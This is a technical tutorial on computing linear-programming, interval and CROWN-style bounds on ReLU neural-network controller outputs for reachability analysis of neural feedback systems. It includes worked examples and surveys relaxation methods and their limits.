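# Bounding a neural network controller's output with linear programs, and using the bounds as control constraints in reachability analysis

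## Neural network controllers and the question of which states they reach

A neural network controller is a trained network that takes the state of a machine, such as the position and speed of a drone, as input and outputs the machine's next command. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, name aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots as fields where such controllers are now common. They call the machine and its network together a neural feedback system. Other authors call it a "neural feedback loop" or "neural-network control system". The system has feedback because each command changes the state, and the new state is the network's next input.

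Engineers rarely know the exact state from which such a system will start, so to check its safety they specify a region of possible starting states and a second region that the system must never enter, such as an obstacle or the airspace around another aircraft. Reachability analysis computes the states that the system can reach from the first region and checks whether any of them lie in the second. The analysis can also run backward from an obstacle to compute its backprojection set, which contains the states from which the given controller leads the system into the obstacle. Forward analysis is more common, according to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), because propagating a set backward through a neural network is particularly hard.

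### The closed loop

The basic model works in discrete time, with one command per time step:

x' = Ax + Bu + c

The state x is a list of numbers, u is the control input, and x' is the state one step later. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B describes how the control input affects it, and c is a constant push such as gravity. For example, a cart on a rail has position p, velocity v and a commanded acceleration u that lasts one second. Its equations are p' = p + v + u/2 and v' = v + u, which fit the form above with c = 0. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same form, with bounded noise added to the motion and to the measurements.

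The control input comes from the policy, the neural network π, so u = π(x). Putting this into the equation gives the closed loop, a single function f that takes each state to the next one:

f(x) = Ax + Bπ(x) + c

The policy is a feedforward ReLU network, so numbers pass through it in one direction, layer by layer. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies relu(z) = max(0, z) to the sum. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it unchanged and is called "on", and if the sum is negative, the neuron outputs 0 and is called "off". The last layer also computes weighted sums and adds biases, but it doesn't apply relu.

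While the same neurons stay on, the network computes a single affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. The policy is therefore piecewise affine, and it moves from one piece to another when a neuron switches on or off. The difficulty of analysing the policy comes from this switching.

### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single state and two neurons is small enough to work out by hand, and it already shows most of what happens in larger ones:

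x' = x + u, with π(x) = relu(x) − relu(x + 1)

Here A and B are both 1 and c is 0. The first neuron switches at x = 0 and the second at x = −1, which gives three pieces.

| State | relu(x) | relu(x + 1) | Control input u | Next state x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | x + 1 | −(x + 1) | −1 |
| x ≥ 0 | x | x + 1 | −1 | x − 1 |

The policy moves a positive state one unit to the left, leaves a state below −1 unchanged, and moves any state in between to −1.

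Now let the starting state be anywhere from −2 to 2. The control input then takes exactly the values from −1 to 0. States from −2 to −1 stay where they are, states from −1 to 0 all land on −1, and states from 0 to 2 land between −1 and 1, so the set of possible next states is exactly [−2, 1]. Another step gives [−2, 0], and a third gives [−2, −1], where every state stays where it is. These are the forward reachable sets of the example. In general, Everett, Habibi and colleagues define the reachable set at step 0 as the starting set, and each later one as the image under f of the one before.

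### What simulation leaves open

The obvious way to check a controller is to simulate it from many starting states and see whether any trajectory hits the obstacle. A single collision proves the system unsafe, but if there are none, the simulations show only that the tested starting states are safe.

A small change to the example makes the gap concrete. Add this term, built from three more ReLU neurons, to the policy:

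3000 · [relu(x − 1.004) − 2·relu(x − 1.005) + relu(x − 1.006)]

The term is zero except between 1.004 and 1.006, where it forms a spike of height 3. Simulating the changed system from the 401 states −2, −1.99, ..., 2 gives exactly the same results as before. But from x = 1.005, the control input is now 2 instead of −1, and the next state is 3.005, which is outside [−2, 1]. Random sampling is also likely to miss the spike, with a probability of about 61% for a thousand uniformly random starting states.

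A trained network can have a slope of 3000 without an unusually large weight, because slopes multiply from layer to layer. Five successive weights of 5 give a slope of 3125. The samples would become a proof if combined with a limit on how fast the output can change between them, but sampling cannot establish that limit because it must hold for every state in the range. Even with the limit, the number of samples needed grows rapidly with the number of state variables. For a vehicle with six state variables, a grid as fine as the one above has about 4 × 10¹⁵ points.

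Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note that testing helps to find bad behaviour but cannot prove its absence, so rare catastrophic failures may remain. Simulation can also mislead if the simulator models the world incorrectly. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, examined two networks trained in a highway-driving simulator and used formal verification to characterise all their unsafe behaviour. They found numerous counterexamples, which they took as a sign that the simulator did not match the written specification of the task, a mismatch that more runs in that simulator would not have fixed.

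### Enclosing the reachable set

Reachability analysis covers every starting state at once, but the exact reachable set can have a complicated shape. The usual remedy is to compute a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it, called an over-approximation. For example, the places a robot can be after one step might form an irregular region on a floor plan. If a rectangle contains that whole region and an obstacle lies entirely outside the rectangle, the robot cannot hit the obstacle at that step. This check doesn't require the region's exact outline, only certainty that the rectangle contains it.

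If the rectangle overlaps the obstacle, nothing follows. The overlap may contain ink, or only blank paper.

An analysis that works this way is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe system as safe, though it may fail to certify a safe one. In the example, suppose an obstacle occupies the states from −4 to −2.5. The true set of next states, [−2, 1], misses it. The enclosure [−2.2, 1.3] also misses it, which proves that the first step is safe. A cruder method that returns [−3, 2] is equally sound, since [−3, 2] also contains [−2, 1], but this enclosure overlaps the obstacle, so it doesn't prove that the step is safe.

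The rectangle generalises to a box, a set of states given by a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. A one-dimensional box is an interval. With two limits per coordinate, a six-dimensional box takes twelve numbers to write down. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) define the one-step task as finding lower and upper limits that enclose every possible next state, given a box of current states.

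For several steps, the analyst encloses the next states in a box, uses that box as the new starting set, and repeats. This remains sound because enlarging a starting set can't remove states from its image, so each box contains every state the system can reach at that step. If every box misses the obstacle, the system is safe for as many steps as there are boxes. However, any states in a box that the system can't reach also become starting states for the next step, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) warns that running the steps in sequence like this can leave a coarse result.

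### Linear programs and the cost of an exact answer

To find the tightest box around the next states, we minimise and maximise each coordinate of x' over the starting box. This gives two optimisation problems per coordinate, each of which would be a linear program if the policy were affine.

A linear program has real-valued variables, a linear function of them to maximise or minimise (the objective), and a set of linear equations and inequalities that they must satisfy (the constraints). A solver returns the best value of the objective and values of the variables that achieve it, unless no values satisfy the constraints (the program is infeasible) or the objective can improve without limit, in which case it reports that instead. On the middle piece of the example, the lowest control input is the answer to a linear program with two variables: minimise u, subject to u = −x − 1, x ≥ −1 and x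 ≤ 0. The solver returns −1, attained at x = 0. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Linear constraints cannot describe the ReLU exactly. The points that satisfy a set of linear constraints form a convex region, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The ReLU's graph is not convex, because it contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5).

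One way to handle this is to solve a separate linear program for each combination of neurons being on or off, adding the inequalities that enforce that combination. The example has two neurons, so there are four cases. The case with the first neuron on and the second off is infeasible because it requires both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −1. The other three cases are the rows of the table. Solving them over the box [−2, 2] gives control inputs of exactly 0, from −1 to 0, and exactly −1, which together cover the true range [−1, 0] exactly.

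With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), addressed this problem for 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there can be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into an on-case and an off-case only when the repairs do not resolve them. Many neurons never needed splitting, and the algorithm proved several properties of the networks, for example that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

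They also argued that no method can be expected to do well on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies other given linear constraints. In safety work, the output constraints describe the bad outcome, so "yes" means that a violation exists. A problem is in NP if a short certificate can confirm every "yes", and here a violating input is such a certificate. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently.

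Katz and colleagues encoded 3-SAT in a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause, because 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. Requiring these values to sum to the number of clauses ensures that every clause holds.

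Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof published by Katz and colleagues. Network inputs are real numbers, so the translation needs a device that forces each input close to 0 or 1, but the original device also accepts 0.5. Katz and colleagues also had not shown that a violating input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which neurons are on as the certificate and check it with a linear program. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so restricting attention to shallow networks does not avoid the hardness. If the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the hardness comes from the neurons switching on and off.

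NP-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for exact verification would give one for every problem in NP, and whether such algorithms exist is the open question of P versus NP. It does not establish that exact verification takes exponential time. For years researchers could reach that kind of conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with algorithms that, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), run in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), only slightly below exponential. The paper proposes falling back on an older and weaker conjecture, under which many of the former lower bounds survive almost unchanged.

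None of this speeds up checking a controller. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method outperforms the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only when there are around 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables.

The results above concern a single pass through the network. Over a fixed number of steps, the exact reachable set still has a finite description, because the ReLU network and the linear motion each map a region with flat sides to a finite collection of such regions. With no limit on the number of steps, no general algorithm can decide whether the system reaches a given target. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this even for x' = u, where the next state is simply the network's output. A network with three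 inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers can carry out one step of a simple counter machine, so an algorithm that decided whether the loop ever reaches a target could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. Particular systems can still be easy to analyse. In the example, the reachable set stops changing after three steps, so computing those steps covers all later ones.

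Most practical methods therefore fix a number of steps and give up exactness within each one. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes the common approach of replacing each nonlinear activation function with a convex region that contains it. For a ReLU, this can be the triangle relaxation, the smallest such region. One linear program then covers all the on-off cases, and its bounds on the control input are sound because the relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce.

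## The linear program that bounds the output over a box

The variables of the linear program are the coordinates of the state x, the input z and output h of each hidden neuron, and the coordinates of the control input u.

The constraints follow the network layer by layer. The box sets a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate of x. Each neuron's weighted sum z gives one equality, and so does each coordinate of u. These constraints are exact, and only the relu step from z to h needs an approximation. The constraints for that step depend on the neuron's pre-activation bounds, two numbers l and m such that l ≤ z ≤ m for every state in the box.

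| Pre-activation bounds | The neuron over the box | Constraints on h |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | always on | h = z |
| m ≤ 0 | always off | h = 0 |
| l < 0 < m | unstable: may be on or off | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l) |

The three inequalities in the last row are the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers (2017) proposed for ReLU neurons in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z keep h on or above the ReLU's graph. The third keeps h on or below the line joining the graph's endpoints, (l, 0) and (m, m). Together they leave a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (m, m). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, because all three corners lie on the graph and any convex region that contains them must contain the whole triangle.

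The error is largest at z = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0 but the relaxed one can output anything up to −lm/(m − l). This maximum is 0.5 with l = −1 and m = 1, and 5 with l = −10 and m = 10. A neuron that only just switches within the box adds little error. With l = −0.01 and m = 10, the error is at most about 0.01.

Minimising a coordinate of u subject to all these constraints gives its lower LP bound, and maximising it gives its upper bound, so a policy with two control inputs needs four linear programs. Apart from rounding error in the solver, the bounds are sound, because the values that the real network computes for any state in the box satisfy every constraint. Each coordinate of the network's output therefore lies between its two LP bounds.

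### The example over [−2, 2]

The policy in the one-dimensional example is π(x) = relu(x) − relu(x + 1), and its true range over this box is [−1, 0]. With h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(x + 1), the output is u = h₁ − h₂.

The simplest way to bound u is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. The neurons' inputs lie in [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], so h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 3]. The limits on h₁ − h₂ are then 0 − 3 = −3 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range, [−3, 2], is five times as wide as the true one. An output of −3 is impossible because h₁ = 0 requires x ≤ 0, while h₂ = 3 requires x = 2. Interval arithmetic includes it anyway because it treats the neurons' ranges as independent, even though both neurons depend on the same x.

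The linear program does keep x as a shared variable. Both neurons are unstable, and their triangles are:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ (x + 2)/2

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x + 1, h₂ ≤ 3(x + 2)/4

For a given x, u is smallest when h₁ is lowest and h₂ is highest, which gives max(0, x) − 3(x + 2)/4. This falls from 0 at x = −2 to −1.5 at x = 0, then rises to −1 at x = 2. The largest u is (x + 2)/2 − max(0, x + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when x = −1. The LP bounds are therefore [−1.5, 0.5], which is twice as wide as the true range but less than half as wide as [−3, 2].

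| LP bound | State | Relaxed h₁ (real) | Relaxed h₂ (real) | Relaxed u (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | x = 0 | 0 (0) | 1.5 (1) | −1.5 (−1) |
| Upper | x = −1 | 0.5 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0) |

The states are correct, since the real policy reaches its minimum of −1 at x = 0 and its maximum of 0 at x = −1. In each row, the whole error of 0.5 comes from a single neuron whose relaxed output lies above its graph.

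The program lacks a constraint that links h₁ and h₂. The input of h₂ is always 1 more than the input of h₁, so h₁ − h₂ always lies in [−1, 0], but the triangles don't include this constraint. Better pre-activation bounds wouldn't help, because [−2, 2] and [−1, 3] are already exact and each triangle is already the smallest possible.

Comparing relaxed and real values at the state that attains the bound can also help diagnose larger networks. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use this comparison to find the neurons responsible for a failed proof. In their example, two neurons have equal weight in the output, one with pre-activation bounds −2 and 18 and the other with −4 and 4. If that state puts their inputs at 8 and 0 respectively, the error is 1 for the first neuron and 2 for the second,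 even though the first has wider bounds.

### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

Writing down the program's triangles requires l and m for every hidden neuron. In the example they were obvious, since each neuron takes the state directly as input. They are less obvious in a deeper network, where a neuron's input depends on earlier neurons that may be unstable.

Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds for any layer. To get l, each positive weight is multiplied by the lower limit of the corresponding previous output and each negative weight by the upper limit, and the products are added to the bias. Swapping the limits gives m. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It is exact for the first hidden layer, because the coordinates of a box vary independently, but in later layers it ignores how the neurons' outputs depend on each other, as it did in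 the example.

Using the linear program itself takes more computation. Once the first layer has its triangles, two small programs for each neuron in the second layer minimise and maximise its input. The results give the triangles for the second layer, and the process repeats for each layer up to the output. The programs within a layer can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order.

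The number of linear programs is manageable for a controller. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, so after interval arithmetic on the first layer there are at most 500 programs for the hidden neurons and 10 for the outputs. Using interval arithmetic on every hidden layer would leave only the 10 output programs. But an analysis that uses many boxes must solve the programs again for each box, and Li, Song and Li point out that linear-programming solvers mostly run on CPUs, so they are awkward to combine with verifiers that process thousands of cases at once on GPUs.

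Adding one neuron to the example shows how the extra computation can tighten the bounds. Suppose a second layer has a neuron with input z = h₁ − h₂ + 2. Its real input ranges from 1 to 2, so the neuron is always on. The two small programs give l = 0.5 and m = 2.5. Because l is positive, this proves the neuron is always on, and the constraint becomes h = z, which adds no error. Interval arithmetic gives l = −1 and m = 4, so the neuron has to be treated as unstable and gets a triangle with upper edge h ≤ 4(z + 1)/5. Even though the other constraints hold z to at most 2.5, h can then reach 2.8. If the next layer multiplies h by 10, the extra 0.3 becomes 3.

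In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) identify this build-up as one of three sources of looseness and expect it to be worst in very deep or recurrent networks. The other two are the error at each unstable neuron and the use of l and m to describe neurons in the same layer separately.

Combining interval arithmetic with linear programs often makes sense. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes progressive bounds tightening, which starts with interval arithmetic and runs the linear program only where it could still improve the model. If the interval bounds already prove that a neuron is always on or always off, its constraint is exact, and tighter bounds would not improve it. The interval bounds for the extra neuron above straddle zero, so we solve a linear program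 for its lower limit. The result is 0.5, which proves that the neuron is always on, so the program for the upper limit is unnecessary.

Ehlers also starts from interval arithmetic, but then minimises and maximises the value of every node in the relaxed network, rebuilds the triangles from the improved bounds, and can repeat the cycle. He also adds the property under investigation as a constraint. This tightens the bounds further, but if the property describes a violation, the new l and m hold only for inputs in the box that could produce it. Computing the policy's output range over the whole box therefore requires leaving that constraint out.

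### Tanh and sigmoid

Many controllers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid does the same from 0 to 1. The smallest convex region around such a curve generally has a boundary that is partly straight and partly curved, as Salman and colleagues show for tanh. A linear program can't represent the curved part exactly, so straight lines must enclose the curve instead.

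One way to find a valid line is to choose its slope, then shift it until it lies entirely above or below the curve. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal et al., 2026) applies this method to a wide range of functions. For an activation function σ and slope a, the upper line is az + b, where b is the largest value of σ(z) − az for z between l and m. For the lower line, b is the smallest value. These extremes can occur only at l, at m, or where the curve's slope equals a.

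For tanh, the slope at z is 1 − tanh²(z), so the points to check are z = ±artanh(√(1 − a)), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Take l = −1, m = 2 and a = 0.5. The points are then about −0.881 and 0.881. The largest difference occurs at 0.881 and the smallest at −0.881, and together they give:

0.5z − 0.267 ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.267

The same method works for the sigmoid, whose slope is σ(1 − σ) and therefore equals a where σ(z) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − a). In both cases, a few evaluations are enough to prove that a line is valid over the whole interval.

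Every slope gives a valid line, so a linear program can include several lines, and each new one cuts off more of the empty space around the curve. Some newer functions have no formula for the points where the slope equals a. For such functions, Kern and colleagues first enclose the curve between two chains of straight segments, using a known limit on how fast the function can change. They build the chains once and then shift lines against the segments instead of the curve.

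### How the relaxation became a method of its own

Ehlers proposed the triangle as part of a search for an exact answer, not as a way to bound a network's output. The search fixes neurons as on or off one at a time. Before each new choice, a linear-programming solver checks whether the relaxed network can still satisfy the required property. If it can't, the search drops every combination that extends the current choices. Ehlers tested the method on collision avoidance and handwritten digits.

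At about the same time, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) directly addressed the problem of finding the range of a network's outputs over a set of inputs. The method alternates between a fast local search, which improves on the best output found so far, and a mixed-integer program, which either finds a better one or proves that none exists. It too aims to find the true range, and it needs a combinatorial search to do so.

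Wong and Kolter (2017) used the relaxation without the search in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They wanted to train image classifiers whose answer provably stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount. The altered images form a box around the original, so the task, as with a controller, is to bound a network's output over a box.

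Wong and Kolter considered it impractical to solve the full linear program for every image and every wrong answer, so they used duality. A linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual, a companion problem that maximises another. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid lower limit on the original minimum, even if the point is far from optimal. Wong and Kolter calculate such a point in one backward pass through a slightly modified network, and they obtain the pre-activation bounds layer by layer from the same calculation. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they trained a classifier with a proven error of less than 5.8% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. CROWN, a later method in the same family, also bounds networks without a solver.

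### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

By 2019 there were many fast methods of this kind, and Salman and colleagues tested whether solving the linear program properly would make the bounds much tighter. They first showed that the existing methods based on linear relaxation all fit one framework, in which each activation function gets its own convex enclosure. For ReLU networks, the tightest member of the framework is the triangle program with the best l and m that the program itself can provide. They also proved that taking the dual of either the relaxed problem or the original one doesn't give a tighter bound than this.

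They then ran that tightest version in full, using a cluster of 1,000 nodes to solve the two programs for each hidden neuron and the final programs for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared this version with Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound and with a mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem. The table gives some of the results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, measured by the share of MNIST test images that some permitted change causes the network to misclassify. Each relaxation gives an upper bound on that share, and the mixed-integer solver gives a range where it ran out of time.

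| How the network was trained | Change per pixel | Fast dual bound | Full linear program | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43% to 48.67% |
| On images altered to fool it | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25% to 34.37% |
| To do well on the fast dual bound | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |

The full program improved the fast bound by about ten percentage points in the upper two rows but still left a large gap. Another test on MNIST measured how much every pixel could change before the classifier became vulnerable. For networks trained normally or on altered images, the provable amount was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change an attack needed. That test covered only ten images per dataset because of the computation required.

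The bottom row matters for controllers as well. The same relaxation is fairly accurate on a network whose training favoured easy bounds, so an engineer can reduce its looseness through training. In the example, the looseness came from how the network calculates the policy rather than from the policy itself. The function relu(x) − relu(x + 1) is identical to relu(1 − relu(x + 1)) − 1, but in the second form even interval arithmetic is exact on [−2, 2], because the inner ReLU lies in [0, 3], the outer one in [0, 1], and the output in [−1, 0].

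Rewriting the network cannot always make the triangle exact, though. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable can be computed by some network on which the triangle is exact. With two variables, this fails even for the maximum of two numbers. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a result from the same line of research that the triangle does not give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this maximum.

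### Relaxing several neurons together

The limit found in 2019 applies only if each neuron's enclosure relates its output only to its own input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids this limit while still treating neurons one at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so its inequalities can use the previous layer's individual outputs instead of only their weighted sum. On a standard set of test networks, its fast algorithm beat the strongest possible method within the 2019 limit. This relaxation would make no difference in the example, because each neuron there has a single input and the region is the same triangle.

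Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that involve the outputs of several neurons. In the example, two are enough:

−1 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0

With them the LP bounds become exactly [−1, 0]. More generally, a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. A policy with one hidden layer is a linear function of that layer's outputs plus a constant, so the smallest convex region around those outputs jointly would always give the exact range. Finding and storing the inequalities that describe this region is difficult because their number can grow very quickly.

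For deeper networks, even unlimited effort within each layer does not suffice. Mao and colleagues prove this with a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1. The first layer calculates

a = relu(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and b = relu(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network outputs |a − 1| + |b − 1|. The first layer can produce (a, b) = (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex region around the real values must include that point, and there the output is 0. The true minimum is 1. Later layers can't repair the damage, because their constraints don't exclude any values that the earlier layers' constraints allow.

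They also show that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. The same holds for sigmoid and tanh. However, multi-neuron relaxations become exact if one splits the inputs into suitable regions or rewrites the network with additional neurons. The triangle relaxation has no such universal rewriting, as the larger-of-two-numbers case shows, so relaxing neurons together is an improvement, though not a complete solution.

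Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, combine only two or three neurons, picking those whose separate relaxations seem to loosen the output bounds most. For each type of constraint they consider, a group of two neurons gives 4 joint inequalities, a group of three gives 20 and a group of four gives 72. They added the technique to Marabou, an exact verifier that grew out of Reluplex, and used it once at the start of each run. They tested it on 344 problems involving image classifiers with several kinds of activation function, with a time limit of 14,100 seconds per problem.

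| Initial bounds | Problems solved | Average time for solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint bounds for two or three chosen neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

So the tightest relaxation was the least useful overall, because calculating it used up the time. However, on one network with a multiplication and a softmax layer, joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36 problems, while the selective version solved 29. On dozens of easy problems, the plain method was fastest because they didn't need the additional bounds. These times are for a complete verifier, which can recover from loose initial bounds by searching. In a reachability analysis that only uses the bounds, looser bounds would directly produce larger sets.

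### Binary variables and the exact range

Adding one variable per unstable neuron, restricted to the values 0 and 1, removes the relaxation error altogether. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables are real numbers and others are integers. For a neuron with l < 0 < m, the constraints are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − q), h ≤ mq, with q equal to 0 or 1

If q = 1, the constraints h ≤ z and h ≥ z force h = z, so the neuron is on. If q = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it is off. Every solution now corresponds to a real run of the network, so minimising and maximising u gives its exact range.

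If q may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints again give the triangle. h can be largest when its two upper limits are equal, at q = (z − l)/(m − l). Both limits are then m(z − l)/(m − l), which is the triangle's upper edge. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) describes this relaxation to a linear program and notes that its tightness depends strongly on l and m.

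The choice of constants can also loosen the bound. A common version, which *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) gives as the standard one, replaces both −l and m with the larger of the two, often called "big M". For h₂ in the example, where l = −1 and m = 3, both constants become 3. The exact answer stays the same, but when q can take fractional values, the lower bound on u drops from −1.5 to −2.

This affects the running time, because a mixed-integer solver starts from the relaxed program and then branches. In the example, the first relaxation gives −1.5 with q = 0.5 for h₂. The solver splits that neuron into an on-case, where the minimum is −1, and an off-case, where it is 0. Neither case needs another split, so −1 is the exact minimum. Splitting h₁ in the same way gives the exact maximum of 0. Tighter bounds at the start mean fewer splits but take time to calculate. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues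 (2023) study how to balance the two in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*.

The example also shows why some of the binary variables are unnecessary. When the solver minimises h₁ − h₂, raising h₁ above its graph would only increase the objective, so h₁ is exact without a binary variable and only h₂ needs one. When it maximises h₁ − h₂, only h₁ needs one. Xu and colleagues prove that this removes half of the binary variables in the last hidden layer, counted over both programs, and that no comparable reduction is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP.

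The method still gets tight pre-activation bounds throughout the network by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last. These bounds show that many later neurons are always on or always off, so they need no binary variable. The method cut verification time by up to 58.3% against MIPVerify, 74.5% against Marabou and 66.7% against β-CROWN, which are also exact verifiers.

Even with these savings, the number of splits can grow exponentially. Computing the exact range may be practical for a small controller and a few boxes, and some reachability methods for nonlinear systems build on the same encoding. With thousands of boxes, computing the exact range is usually too slow, and even solving the relaxed program for every neuron may be too slow.

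## Affine bounds computed without a solver

Solving linear programs slows down an analysis that needs bounds for thousands of boxes. A faster method encloses the graph of each unstable neuron between two straight lines, then combines the lines using only matrix multiplication. This gives affine upper and lower bounds on the policy's output that hold throughout the box. These bounds can vary with the state, whereas an LP bound is a single number for the whole box.

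*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, to certify image classifiers. CROWN generalises an earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, which handled only ReLU networks and gave each neuron's two bounding lines the same slope.

### Back-substitution

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l and m, CROWN uses these lines:

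az ≤ relu(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1

The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope a from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the ReLU's graph. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the triangle's two lower edges. Neurons that are always on or always off need no approximation.

To find an upper bound on one control input, start from the output layer, which expresses u as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. Then replace each neuron's output h with one of its lines:

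- If h has a positive coefficient, use the upper line, because a larger h makes the sum larger.
- If h has a negative coefficient, use the lower line, because a smaller h makes the sum larger.

The sum now depends on the neurons' inputs. Each input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute those sums, collect the terms, and repeat the replacement one layer further back. The process ends when only the state x remains. For a lower bound, swap the two lines. This is back-substitution, and for all control inputs together it gives

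Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in the box.

Φ and Ψ are matrices with one row per control input and one column per state variable, and β and α are lists of constants.

Finding the extremes of an affine function over a box doesn't require a solver either, because each state variable can be set separately to whichever limit is worse. For one control input, if the box limits state variable j to the range from pⱼ to qⱼ, then

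maximum of Ψx + α = α + Σⱼ [max(Ψⱼ, 0)·qⱼ + min(Ψⱼ, 0)·pⱼ]

minimum of Φx + β = β + Σⱼ [max(Φⱼ, 0)·pⱼ + min(Φⱼ, 0)·qⱼ]

For example, if the upper bound is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, its maximum is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

Back-substitution can also start from a weighted combination of outputs. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) uses this to bound a system in the directions that matter for a particular obstacle. Bounding the combination directly can be much tighter than bounding each output and combining the results. Suppose a policy outputs two control inputs, u₁ and u₂, that are always equal because they have the same output weights. The coefficients of u₁ − u₂ then cancel before any neuron is replaced by its affine bounds, which proves that the difference is 0. Bounding each control input between −1 and 1 would prove only that the difference lies between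 −2 and 2.

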